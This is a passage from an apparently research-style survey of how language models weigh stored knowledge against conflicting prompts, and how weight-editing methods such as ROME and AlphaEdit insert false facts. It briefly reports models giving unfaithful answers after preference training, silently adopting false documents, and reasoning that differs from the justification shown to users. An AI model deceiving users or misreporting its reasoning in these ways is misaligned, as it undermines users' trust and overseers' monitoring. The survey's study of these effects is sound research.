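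All this weakens the case that making models more accurate makes them less able to update. Some methods may improve accuracy very little. Others reduce errors by making the model decline to answer more often, which could make updating easier or harder. A model that declines to answer from memory might readily accept a document because it has no competing answer, or it might have learned to decline even when the document contains the answer.

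### What happens to updating after factuality training

No published test seems to measure how well models accept new facts after training with FLAME, FactAlign, F-DPO, KnowRL, FactGRPO or FAITH. The benchmark by Amatya and colleagues supplies no documents. The closest evidence is the drop that Bi and colleagues found in models trained to decline or to judge their own answers, but there are no accuracy scores to compare it with. *Context-DPO* (2024) tested the reverse effect and reported that training a model to follow its context did not harm its performance on TruthfulQA.

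The remaining evidence comes from training models to follow instructions, answer questions about documents, and solve puzzles, rather than to be factual. It still shows that training can change how much a model relies on its memory versus supplied text, and factuality training involves some of the same conditions.

### Instruction tuning on answers already in memory

Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests by imitating sample answers. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) expected it to make models rely more on supplied text, and at first it did. They tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on three public datasets and, during training, tested them with passages that contradicted their stored knowledge. On one dataset, Llama 2's rate of answering from the passage rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35% as training continued. Its scores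 on standard benchmarks rose throughout.

To find the cause, Goyal and colleagues removed different kinds of examples from the training data:

| Training data | Did reliance on the passage fall again? |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | Yes |
| Alpaca without examples naming countries or capitals, tested on capitals | Yes |
| Only the Alpaca examples that come with a text | Yes |
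| SQuAD, where the text always contains the answer | Yes |
| Alpaca or SQuAD without the 25% of examples easiest to answer without the text | Barely or not at all |

The second row rules out the simplest explanation, that the model had memorised the facts it was later tested on. The last row suggests another explanation, that the text in some examples is redundant. If the question is which country Lionel Messi plays for and the text is an overview of his career, the model can answer correctly without reading the text.

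Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a one-layer model. Leaving out a term for the relation, the score it gives to an answer a is

score(a) = A_c v_c(a) + A_s v_s(a)

A_c is the model's attention to the supplied text, and A_s is its attention to the subject of the question. The v terms measure how strongly the text and the subject each point to the answer. If the text is "Bangkok" and the question is about Thailand's capital, both can point to Bangkok.

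Early in training, the largest errors are on questions that only the text can answer, so each step raises A_c. Once the model has learned to use the text, those errors shrink, and most of the remaining error comes from questions whose answer is also in memory. For these, the subject predicts the answer better than the text does, so training shifts attention back to the subject and raises A_s. If a later prompt names a different capital from the one in memory, the larger A_s pulls the answer towards the memorized one. The formal proof covers only the first steps of training under simplifying assumptions, but it predicts the pattern in the full-sized models, including the effect of removing redundant examples.

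The same analysis shows that adding examples of pure recall, with no accompanying text, shifts attention further towards the subject. Factuality training consists largely of such examples, and FLAME restricts its factual examples to knowledge the model already has. Factuality training could therefore make a model rely more on memory even if its accuracy stayed the same. This is only a prediction, and any effect on updating might be small, because much of the later training in the retest by Amatya and colleagues changed the models very little.

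In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could find a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text, a task that involves no conflict with the model's memory. Most models did worse after instruction tuning, largely because of the chat format, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Without these markers, the recall of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model rose from 92.1% to 95.8%. The tuned models could still read the text but paid less attention to it when it was marked as the user's.

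*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models rejected short, unsupported false statements more often than the base models did. But when a coherent passage presented the same sort of falsehood with evidence, both kinds of model followed it in 88 to 100% of cases. Rejecting unsupported false statements is sensible, so part of what looks like a lost ability to update may be better judgement. That does not explain all of the decline that Goyal and colleagues saw, because one of their tests also used coherent passages.

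Preference training can also make models depart from their assigned task more often. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured such departures at successive stages of ordinary alignment. In a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, one type of unfaithful answer on safety-related tasks rose from 6.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 46.9% after DPO. FLAME and F-DPO also use DPO, but on preference pairs chosen for factual accuracy, so their effect could be quite different.

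### Better answers, less attention to the document

The clearest case of accuracy rising while updating falls is in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026). Xu, Zhao and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions about scientific papers. In this method, a small "student" model writes its own answers and learns from a larger "teacher" model, which supplies better probabilities for each next token. They then changed one crucial fact in each test paper, along with every mention that depended on it, so that the paper supported a different answer.

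| Training | Right, original paper | Right, changed paper | Kept the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Distillation, teacher sees the key passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% |

The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly from the original paper. Across all questions, the share of answers that stayed the same when they should have changed nearly doubled, from about 10% to 19%. The increase was about 5 percentage points where the student had the weakest prior preference for the original answer, and about 20 where it had the strongest. The distilled student was also less likely to decline to answer when the researchers deleted the evidence. These correct refusals fell from 22.0% to 14.4%.

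The study measured accuracy when the model was given a document, so it does not show that knowing more facts makes a model harder to update. Its results fit the explanation by Goyal and colleagues. If each training question comes with only one version of the paper, a student that reads the paper and one that relies on its prior answer can give the same response, so training does not favor either one.

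The last row of the table is strong evidence that the trade-off is avoidable. When the teacher, but not the student, was given the passage that answers the question, the student improved on both the original and the changed papers. Better supervision removed the trade-off, but it depended on human annotations that most training data lack.

### When the training text is informative

Training can also make a model rely too heavily on the documents it is given. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, of which zero, four or eight were from the right field. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, but worse when there were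 no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues likewise found, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, that models trained with supporting text attend to it more and draw less on stored knowledge. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest this happens because, when the documents already contain the information, the model can reduce its training error by reading them and has less need to store the information in its weights.

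This seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues, who found that reliance on the text declined even when every training example included one. A likely explanation is that the text adds more in one kind of training than in the other. An overview of Messi's career adds little to what the model has already learned, whereas relevant documents may considerably help a small model answer a hard exam question. If so, the effect depends on whether training rewards the model for using the documents it includes. The two studies also used different models and tests, and nobody has varied redundancy and relevance together.

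### Reinforcement learning and changed rules

A model trained by reward might become stubborn because its usual answer normally earns the reward. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this in a small puzzle world, where they could control what the models had learned. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest. It fails one time in five by bad luck, but if the lock has changed, it always fails and only a hammer will work. If locks change with probability v, then after k failures the probability that this one has changed is

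π(k) = v / ( v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ )

For v = 5%, this gives a probability of 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Switching to the hammer is better once the probability passes about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice before switching.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a player who followed this formula. The models learned it well, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Frequent exposure to a rule in training did not make models more resistant to evidence against it. Models exposed to it in only 900 games changed their answers less with each failure. In this setting, models that were more familiar with a rule had also learned how often it breaks.

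Reinforcement learning then made the models more decisive. It lowered the probability of choosing the hammer to 10% after one failure, when trying the key again was still better, and raised it to 77% after two.

The outcome was different when the training games had rarely shown anyone switching in time. When the hammer appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch. The models hardly ever tried the hammer, so they could not earn a reward for it. They kept earning rewards for the key, and reinforcement learning reduced the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch.

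These models had about 10 million parameters and were playing a game, so the exact numbers will not transfer. But the mechanism depends on the algorithm, and KnowRL uses a version of the same one. Its questions come without documents, so a model is never rewarded for replacing a remembered answer with a newer one from the prompt. If the model already tends to do this, the training does nothing to preserve that tendency and could weaken it. Adding questions where a supplied document corrects the model's memory would allow the training to reward this behaviour. Some questions would also need documents that are wrong, because otherwise the model could earn the same reward by always accepting the document.

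## How a model chooses between memory and the prompt

Language models vary in how they handle a prompt that contradicts their stored knowledge, even when nobody has modified them for accuracy. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in short passages and found that models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent contradicting passages, and models adopted the new answer about 96% of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026), Jeripity Venkata argues that such results seem contradictory only because researchers have compared different situations, and distinguishes three of them, called regimes.

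### Three regimes of conflict

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. A third of the questions concern obscure subjects, a third better-known ones and a third famous ones, measured by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Page views stand in for how often the model met the fact in training. The "document" for each question is a single sentence that confidently states a false answer of the right kind, such as another director's name. The prompts differ in what surrounds this sentence:

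- In the first regime, the document stands alone. The prompt contains the false sentence and the question, and nothing about the model's own answer.
- In the second, the prompt also contains the stored answer. One version tells the model in a single message what it answered earlier. Another replays a conversation in which the model has already answered. The user then reports that a new source disagrees, gives the false sentence and repeats the question.
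- In the third, an instruction settles which source should win. It tells the model either to answer only from the document, or to use its own knowledge because the document may contain errors.

The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer in the first two regimes. In each cell, the first percentage is for obscure subjects and the second for famous ones.

| Model | Document alone | Told of its earlier answer | After answering in a conversation |
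|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 → 98.7 | 98.0 → 91.3 | 95.3 → 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 → 98.7 | 99.3 → 98.7 | 94.6 → 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 → 97.3 | 96.7 → 98.0 | 96.0 → 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 → 94.0 | 83.3 → 78.0 | 64.4 → 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 → 72.0 | 82.0 → 52.7 | 84.6 → 53.8 |

When the document stood alone, every model except Llama followed it at least 94% of the time, however famous the subject. In the conversation, the subject's fame mattered considerably for every model except Gemini. GPT-5.5 abandoned its answer on 94.6% of the obscure questions and 71.0% of the famous ones. (The paper's discussion of safety mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate for famous facts.) DeepSeek's rates were low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of its replies in the conversation.

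Instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the document essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 still followed the document on 6% of the questions, Claude on 8% and Gemini on 12%, but Llama did so on 51% and DeepSeek on 71%. Gemini had hardly resisted in the conversation, so it evidently can give its stored answer but follows the document by default. Fame still made a difference under this instruction, as Llama followed the document on 56% of the obscure questions and 27% of the famous ones.

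### How far confidence blocks updating

Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted a false sentence about a famous subject almost every time when it appeared alone, but much less often after they had stated their own answer. Their weights were the same in both cases. Bi and colleagues attribute the loss of updating to overconfidence in stored knowledge, but if fame is a fair measure of confidence, then confidence in a stored fact is not enough to make a model reject a conflicting claim. Confidence seems to matter mainly when something in the prompt leads the model to use its stored answer.

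This may help explain some of the losses that Bi and colleagues measured. MeLLo's tentative answers and RECITE's recited passages both put the stored answer into the text next to the new fact, much as the conversation does. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the lower scores.

The flat results for documents that stand alone may not mean that fame has no effect, because rates of 94 to 100% leave little room for one to show. A less assertive document might have revealed it. Fame is also only a rough guide to what a model knows. Without a document, the five models answered 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the stored answers were wrong. Finally, the conversation differs from the other prompts both because the model has already stated an answer and because the user announces that a source disagrees. The announcement alone could make the model less likely to accept the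 document.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured confidence more directly, using the probability that a model gave to the tokens of its own answer, and found a different result. Each prompt supplied one document and did not mention the model's earlier answer. On all six question sets, models adopted the document's answer less often as the probability of their own answer rose. The models were older, and many of the documents contained wildly wrong numbers, which models were also more likely to reject. Still, the finding shows that confidence can matter when a model is given a single document and is not reminded of its earlier answer.

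ClashEval also reports separately how often models keep a wrong stored answer when the document is right and how often they adopt a false answer from the document when the stored one is right. When only the document was right, Claude 3 Opus adopted its answer 90% of the time and kept its own wrong answer 4% of the time. When only the stored answer was right, it kept that answer 59% of the time and adopted the false one 31% of the time. GPT-4o did as well when the document was right, but it adopted 61% of the false answers. Across the six models in the study, rejecting a correct document was far less common than adopting a false answer, occurring in 4 to 7% of cases.

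### Small changes in the prompt

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, provide further evidence that the balance between memory and prompt is not fixed. They tested 31 openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters, some of them several years old. The prompts made statements of the form "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. In 17 of the 31, the stored answer was more likely for countries that are mentioned more frequently, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, possibly because models trained on enough text store even rare facts firmly.

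Wording mattered more than either. Replacing a question with a sentence to continue, beginning "Of course, the capital of", changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer by 95 percentage points. Irrelevant text also had large effects. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model followed the false statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same paragraph made some Qwen3 and Ministral models follow the false statement less often, by as much as 39 points. Only a coherent passage supporting the false statement made every model more likely to adopt it.

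Their results also show why a test has to check whether a model has stored the answer. When the prompt contained a conflicting statement, the smaller models almost never answered questions about who wrote a book from memory. They could not name the writer without the conflicting statement either, so this result does not show that they favor the prompt over memory.

The choice may nevertheless have a simple form inside the model. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a single direction in the hidden state that shifts a model between its stored answer and the one in the prompt. They learned the direction from simple factual conflicts, and it also made models use the prompt more when they had to work from retrieved documents or follow rules. This makes it more plausible that ITI and TruthX accidentally push a model towards its memory, because they could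 overlap with this direction, but it does not show that they do.

### Newer facts that a model has but does not prefer

A model's weights can also contain conflicting information. Suppose its training data end in December 2024 and include nearly two years of text that names Rishi Sunak as the current British Prime Minister, but only about five months that names Keir Starmer. The model might answer "Sunak" when asked who holds the office, even though it has learned about Starmer.

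In June 2026, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, measured how often this happens. From Wikidata they collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that had no instruction tuning, and compared the average log probability per token of the old and new names. A case counted as a conflict between stored facts if it met three conditions:

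1. The model preferred the old name when the question had no date.
2. It preferred the new name when the question included a date on which the new person held the office.
3. With that date, the new name had an average log probability of at least −3 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%.

Putting a short date, such as "In 2024", before the ordinary question brought out the newer name in 61 to 81% of these selected cases, depending on the model. An instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked in only 15 to 42%. A likely reason is that "current" does not identify a year, since text from 2023 also describes its office-holders as current.

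They also used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run to another. They ran the model on the question with and without a date, then copied the hidden state at the last token of the dated question into the same layer of the undated run. At the most effective layer, this changed the answer to the newer name in 72 to 85% of cases. Adding a fixed direction to the hidden state changed the answer in 29 to 62% of cases, compared with 18 to 31% for a random direction of the same size.

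The high recovery rates are less surprising given how the cases were chosen. The sample included only cases where a dated question had already produced the newer name, so another date was likely to produce it too. Patching also worked best in the last third of the network, where the hidden state may already contain the answer the model is about to give, so copying that state may simply transfer the answer. The results do show that the model could produce the newer name from the same weights, without being given it.

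Such cases made up only about 2% of the outdated answers for the smallest model and 13% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each model preferred the older name in 53 to 54% of all records. For the other outdated answers, the model either lacked the newer fact or did not meet the test for having it. For many obscure offices, it may have known neither name, in which case its preference means little.

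### Why the two faults need different remedies

If the model does not have the newer fact, someone has to supply it. Adding a date to the question will not help a model whose training data end in 2024 recall that Andy Burnham became prime minister, and might only encourage it to guess.

If a model has learned a new fact but still gives the old one, a date in the prompt can make it give the new one without a search or any change to the weights. Training on pairs of the model's own answers, as FLAME does, could also help if an up-to-date checker ranks the newer answer higher. A retrieved document could help whether or not the model has learned the new fact, provided the model uses it, but the search may be unnecessary if it has.

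A benchmark that records only whether an answer is current does not distinguish between the two faults. Asking again with a date can roughly separate them. Hossain and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise preference cases from the hidden state, but it did little better than guessing. Developers could instead add the date to every prompt. In the study, the short date left 93 to 98% of the answers to comparison questions unchanged. But a date helps only if the model treats it as correct, which Gemini 3 did not do when told it was 2025.

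All these results come from comparing the probabilities of two names that the researchers supplied. When the models wrote freely, none of the interventions consistently produced the newer name, partly because models without instruction tuning often continued with a definition instead of an answer. Nobody has shown that the same recovery rates hold for current chat models.

### Whether the model mentions the conflict

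A model that chooses the wrong source can still alert the user to the disagreement. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (November 2026) tested how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro do this. They used multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. They then added a document arguing for a wrong option and asked for an answer and a justification of two to four sentences.

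GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their stored answer most often, while Gemini was closer to the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek. Across all five models, answers followed the document most of the time on four of the five question sets. The exception was FaithEval, whose documents make obviously absurd claims. The models had shown that they knew the right answers, so this supports the finding that a model that knows a fact will often still accept a lone document that contradicts it. However, GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their stored answers more often than the near-total acceptance in Jeripity Venkata's study would suggest. The questions in the later study concern professional knowledge, and the request for a justification may lead a model to compare the document with what it knows.

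Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. The most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model gives the document's answer without mentioning that it contradicts the model's stored answer. In a second failure, flagged adoption, the model mentions the conflict but still gives the document's answer. This was most visible in Gemini and Qwen. In every model, responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the stored answer.

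The written reasoning and the final answer often differed in whether they mentioned the conflict. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to users, while Claude mentioned it far more often in the justification. Anyone who monitors only the reasoning would therefore miss many of Claude's warnings, and a user who sees only the answer would miss many of the doubts in the other three models' reasoning.

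Luo and colleagues also placed false documents inside ordinary requests. One document recommended draining the space around the lungs of a patient with a stab wound who needed fluid drained from around the heart. The user asked for help with either personal study notes or an emergency department's treatment protocol. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim more often than any other model. Claude refused more often, particularly when the stakes were high, but was less likely to flag the error when it complied. The other three models made little or no distinction between study notes and a hospital protocol.

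The five models were least likely to warn about plausible errors. They rated each document from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (established knowledge). Nearly all responses flagged the conflict in documents at the bottom of this scale, but only about a quarter did so at the top. A genuine update, such as a report of a new prime minister, would normally be plausible too. The models might well accept it without telling the user that it contradicted what they had learned, which would make it hard to distinguish a correct update from a successful deception.

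### Facts that tend to change

The odds argument implies that a model should give up an answer more readily when the fact is a kind that changes. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, apply the same standard to any conflict between a document and a model's memory. The choice should depend on how often each is right and on the evidence for each. The size of the disagreement does not help with this choice. When they gave a Llama model false documents, its predictions shifted by almost the same amount whether its own answer was right (0.375 on their measure) or wrong (0.367).

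A fixed rule, such as always following the document, cannot meet this standard. With a Qwen3.5 model, methods that followed the document scored between 64 and 72 when the document was correct and between −57 and −74 when it was false. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Following the document works well for recent news from a reliable source and badly for stable facts in unreliable documents.

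Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, found that models adopted an answer from the prompt less often for changeable facts than for static ones, which is the opposite of what one would want. They counted a fact as changeable if its Wikidata entry had more than one edit, and showed three 7-billion-parameter models Wikipedia passages in which they had replaced the answer with a similar one. Llama 2 adopted the replacement for 78% of the static facts and 61% of the changeable ones. The figures were 71% and 52% for Mistral, and 61% and 45% for Qwen2.

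The popularity of a fact did not explain this. Among the changeable facts, how far the passage shifted Llama 2's answers had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits and only 0.10 with the subject's popularity. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that the training text for a changeable fact contains several competing answers, which make a model less likely to adopt a new one. But the passage shifted answers no more or less in models whose answers varied more from one attempt to the next, which does not fit that explanation well. Edits, popularity and the variety of answers together explained only 14% of the variation in how far the answers shifted.

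In the keynote *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025), one of the researchers behind the dataset, calls the result counter-intuitive. She also reports that tests with artificial documents overstate how often models reject information in the prompt, compared with tests that use documents from real searches.

Results from another dataset from the same year suggest the opposite. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found that changeable facts were easier to update, as they expected. They classified facts by the type of relation, counting "head coach of" as changeable and "place of birth" as unchangeable.

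In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reproduced both studies' results, then applied each study's method to the other's data. With DYNAMICQA's method, MuLan's changeable facts were still easier to override. Llama 2 adopted the replacement for 80% of them, compared with 70% of the unchanging ones. With MuLan's method, DYNAMICQA's changeable facts were still harder to override in three of four models. The studies therefore disagree largely because they chose different facts.

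DYNAMICQA's choice is the more doubtful of the two. Its changeable and static facts share the same relations, including some that hardly ever change, such as who directed a film. Of its 2,495 changeable facts, 1,369 had just two edits, which could easily be corrections or changes of spelling. The dataset may therefore show that facts are harder to override when they have a messy editing history, rather than when they really change.

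MuLan's more encouraging result does not hold for every model either. When Dey and colleagues tried its method on three sizes of Gemma 3, changeable facts were easier to update than other facts in the 4-billion-parameter model (47% to 38%), but there was no real difference in the 1-billion and 12-billion models. Both datasets also use invented replacements, so neither tests whether a model accepts a true report that someone new holds an office.

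Among stable facts, the number of edits seems to matter little. Jeripity Venkata counted the Wikidata edits for all 450 subjects in the regimes study and found that the counts did not predict resistance after accounting for fame. The counts could hide an effect because they include every edit to a subject's entry, not only edits to the fact in question. The resistance that famous facts showed in that study is desirable, because who directed a film does not change.

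## Changing facts in the model's weights

A new fact given in the prompt conflicts with the stored one every time someone asks about it. Editing the weights is meant to remove this conflict by changing what the model has stored. The dominant methods are called locate-then-edit methods because they first find the part of the network on which a fact depends and then compute a small change to that part. They almost always change the answer to the edited question, but it is much less certain that the new fact then behaves like one the model learned in training.

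### ROME: one key, one new value

Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, whose last step multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix W. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), treats this matrix as a memory. The input list is the key, k, and the output list, Wk, is the value, which contributes information to the model's answer.

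A standard test case is the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". Darrieux was a French actress, and the edit replaces "French" with "English". ROME goes through these steps:

1. Choose a layer and a token. Meng and colleagues did this by causal tracing: they scrambled the subject's name, restored one hidden state at a time, and looked for the states that brought the right answer back. These were mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Darrieux".
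2. Run the prompt and record the key k* that enters W at that token.
3. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "English" when it takes the place of Wk*.
4. Change W so that k* now produces v*.

The change in the last step is

Δ = (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

The first bracket is the gap between the desired value and the current one. Multiplying Δ by k* gives this gap, so (W + Δ)k* = v*. The matrix C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and it reduces the effect of the change on them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that ROME collects these statistics from a larger corpus. Δ is a "rank-one" matrix because it is the product of one column and one row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify the edited layer.

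Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best at the locations tracing had identified, and took this as evidence that the facts are stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* disputes this inference, reporting surprising differences between where tracing locates a fact and where editing succeeds. An edit can evidently change an answer without changing the place where the model stores the fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) extends the same steps to Mamba, which is not a transformer.

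### AlphaEdit: keeping other facts still

An invented example with two-number keys shows the side effects of an edit. Suppose the value is a single number, positive for "English" and negative for "French", and W is (−2, −1). Darrieux has the key (1, 1), which gives the value −3. A second French actress has the key (1, 0), which gives −2. The edit should raise Darrieux's value by 6, to +3.

| Method | Change to W | Darrieux | Second actress |
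|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −3, French | −2, French |
| Formula without C | (3, 3) | +3, English | +1, English |
| ROME, if the first direction is nine times as common | (0.6, 5.4) | +3, English | −1.4, French |
| Projection | (0, 6) | +3, English | −2, French |

All three changes have the same effect on Darrieux. Without C, the edit also changes the second actress's native language to English. ROME's statistics reduce this side effect, and the projection in the last row removes it. Junfeng Fang and colleagues introduced this kind of projection in *AlphaEdit* (2024).

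AlphaEdit collects the keys of facts it should preserve in a matrix K₀ and computes a projection P that removes every direction these keys use, so that PK₀ = 0. It then applies ΔP instead of Δ:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀

The layer's output for the preserved keys stays the same however large the edit is. To find Δ, AlphaEdit minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

K₁ and V₁ are the keys and desired values of the new facts, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term protects those edits, and the third keeps the change small.

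Protection weakens some edits more than others. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) shows that AlphaEdit makes only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the planned change in a simplified model of a single edit with λ = 1. Here ρ measures how much of the fact's key lies in directions that are still free. In the example above, ρ is 1, so the edit for Darrieux would make half the planned change and end at 0, which favours neither language. Across 500 requests from ZsRE, a set of short factual questions, ρ at the 95th percentile was 49 times as large as at the 5th. An edit can therefore fall short because the fact's key resembles protected keys, regardless of the model's confidence in the old answer.

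### How far the protection holds

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the method with its original code. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a collection of false edits like the one about Darrieux. Their results on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 matched the published figures. The share of cases in which the model rated the new answer above the old one rose from 7.8% to 99.3%, and from 10.6% to 93.4% for paraphrases.

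But the share of correct answers about closely related subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. The guarantee covers only the keys in K₀, which come from a sample of text, so a neighbouring fact outside the sample can still change. Even so, this is far better than simple fine-tuning on the new fact. In tests by Meng and colleagues, GPT-J always learned the new fact this way, but nearly 90% of its answers about neighbouring facts became wrong.

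The original tests stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan went on to 10,000 (the figures are percentages of edits for which the new answer is likelier than the old):

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

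Guessing between two answers would give a score near 50%. Four different models fell to that level at 5,000 edits, and GPT-J then recovered almost completely, which looks more like a fault in the 5,000-edit runs than a natural limit. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. The broader damage at high edit counts is easier to believe because it was gradual. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

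AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5 but not on Gemma 2, where the new answer was more probable than the old one in only 45% of cases. Gemma 2 rescales the feed-forward output before passing it on, and the method's equations do not account for this. AlphaEdit appeared to fail on Phi-3 too, but the unedited Phi-3 already gave almost equal probabilities to right and wrong answers, so the measurement itself may have failed.

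More worryingly, the edited models often wrote incoherent text, and replacing a faulty text-generation function did not fix it. Comparing the probabilities of two answers cannot detect this kind of damage. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the released code or the editing caused the incoherence.

### Do well-known facts resist edits?

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum*, edited about 2,000 answers to news questions into two Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters. They called a fact "known" if the model could already produce the answer under at least some ways of sampling, and "unknown" otherwise. They compared fine-tuning, AlphaEdit and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers. "Success" is the percentage of edits that worked, and "ability" is the average percentage score on reasoning tests after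 editing.

| Method and model | Success, known | Success, unknown | Ability, known | Ability, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, 8B | 84 | 88 | 55 | 55 |
| AlphaEdit, 3B | 82 | 87 | 49 | 49 |
| MEMIT, 8B | 42 | 49 | 45 | 50 |
| MEMIT, 3B | 67 | 73 | 45 | 47 |
| Fine-tuning, 8B | 30 | 35 | 33 | 37 |
| Fine-tuning, 3B | 42 | 48 | 36 | 37 |

Unknown facts were easier to insert than known ones in all six comparisons, by 4 to 7 points. Inserting them also harmed the model's ability less, except with AlphaEdit, where ability was the same for both. Pan and colleagues conclude that a stored answer is hard to overwrite.

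Their definition of "known" does not support this. A fact counts as known if the model can already give the target answer, so the edit reinforces that answer and has no rival answer to overwrite. The "unknown" group, however, may include questions to which the model had a firm wrong answer. The result is still odd, since reinforcing an answer ought to be easier, but it does not measure how hard it is to replace one fact with another.

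Edits succeeded more often for famous subjects than for obscure ones, the opposite of what we would expect if models resisted changes to facts about famous subjects. With AlphaEdit on the 8B model, the success rates were 88% and 82%, and the other methods showed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest that a famous subject has a clearer representation, which makes it easier to find and change. Applying AlphaEdit five times in a row raised the success rate for obscure subjects to 87% but didn't raise it for famous ones. However, when the new claim came in a conversation, most models were less likely to change their answers about famous subjects.

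The CounterFact results are better evidence on overwriting because there the model starts with a different answer. Llama 3 preferred the old answer in more than 92% of cases before editing, and AlphaEdit reversed nearly all of them. An editing procedure searches for a value that makes the model prefer the new answer, so even a strongly stored answer is easy to replace on the exact question. Other questions that depend on the fact are harder to change.

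### Confidence after an edit

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, edited false facts, such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, into ten models. They then subtracted the share of answers that matched the edit from the average probability the model gave its answers. A negative result means the model is underconfident.

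After editing with ROME, this difference fell in all ten models on paraphrased prompts from one of their two datasets. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave the new answer to 67.3% of these prompts, with an average confidence of about 52%. On the exact wording of the edit, the two figures were 97.5% and about 92%. Before the edit, when the old answers counted as right, the figures were 12.5% and 9%. In-context editing usually had a similar effect.

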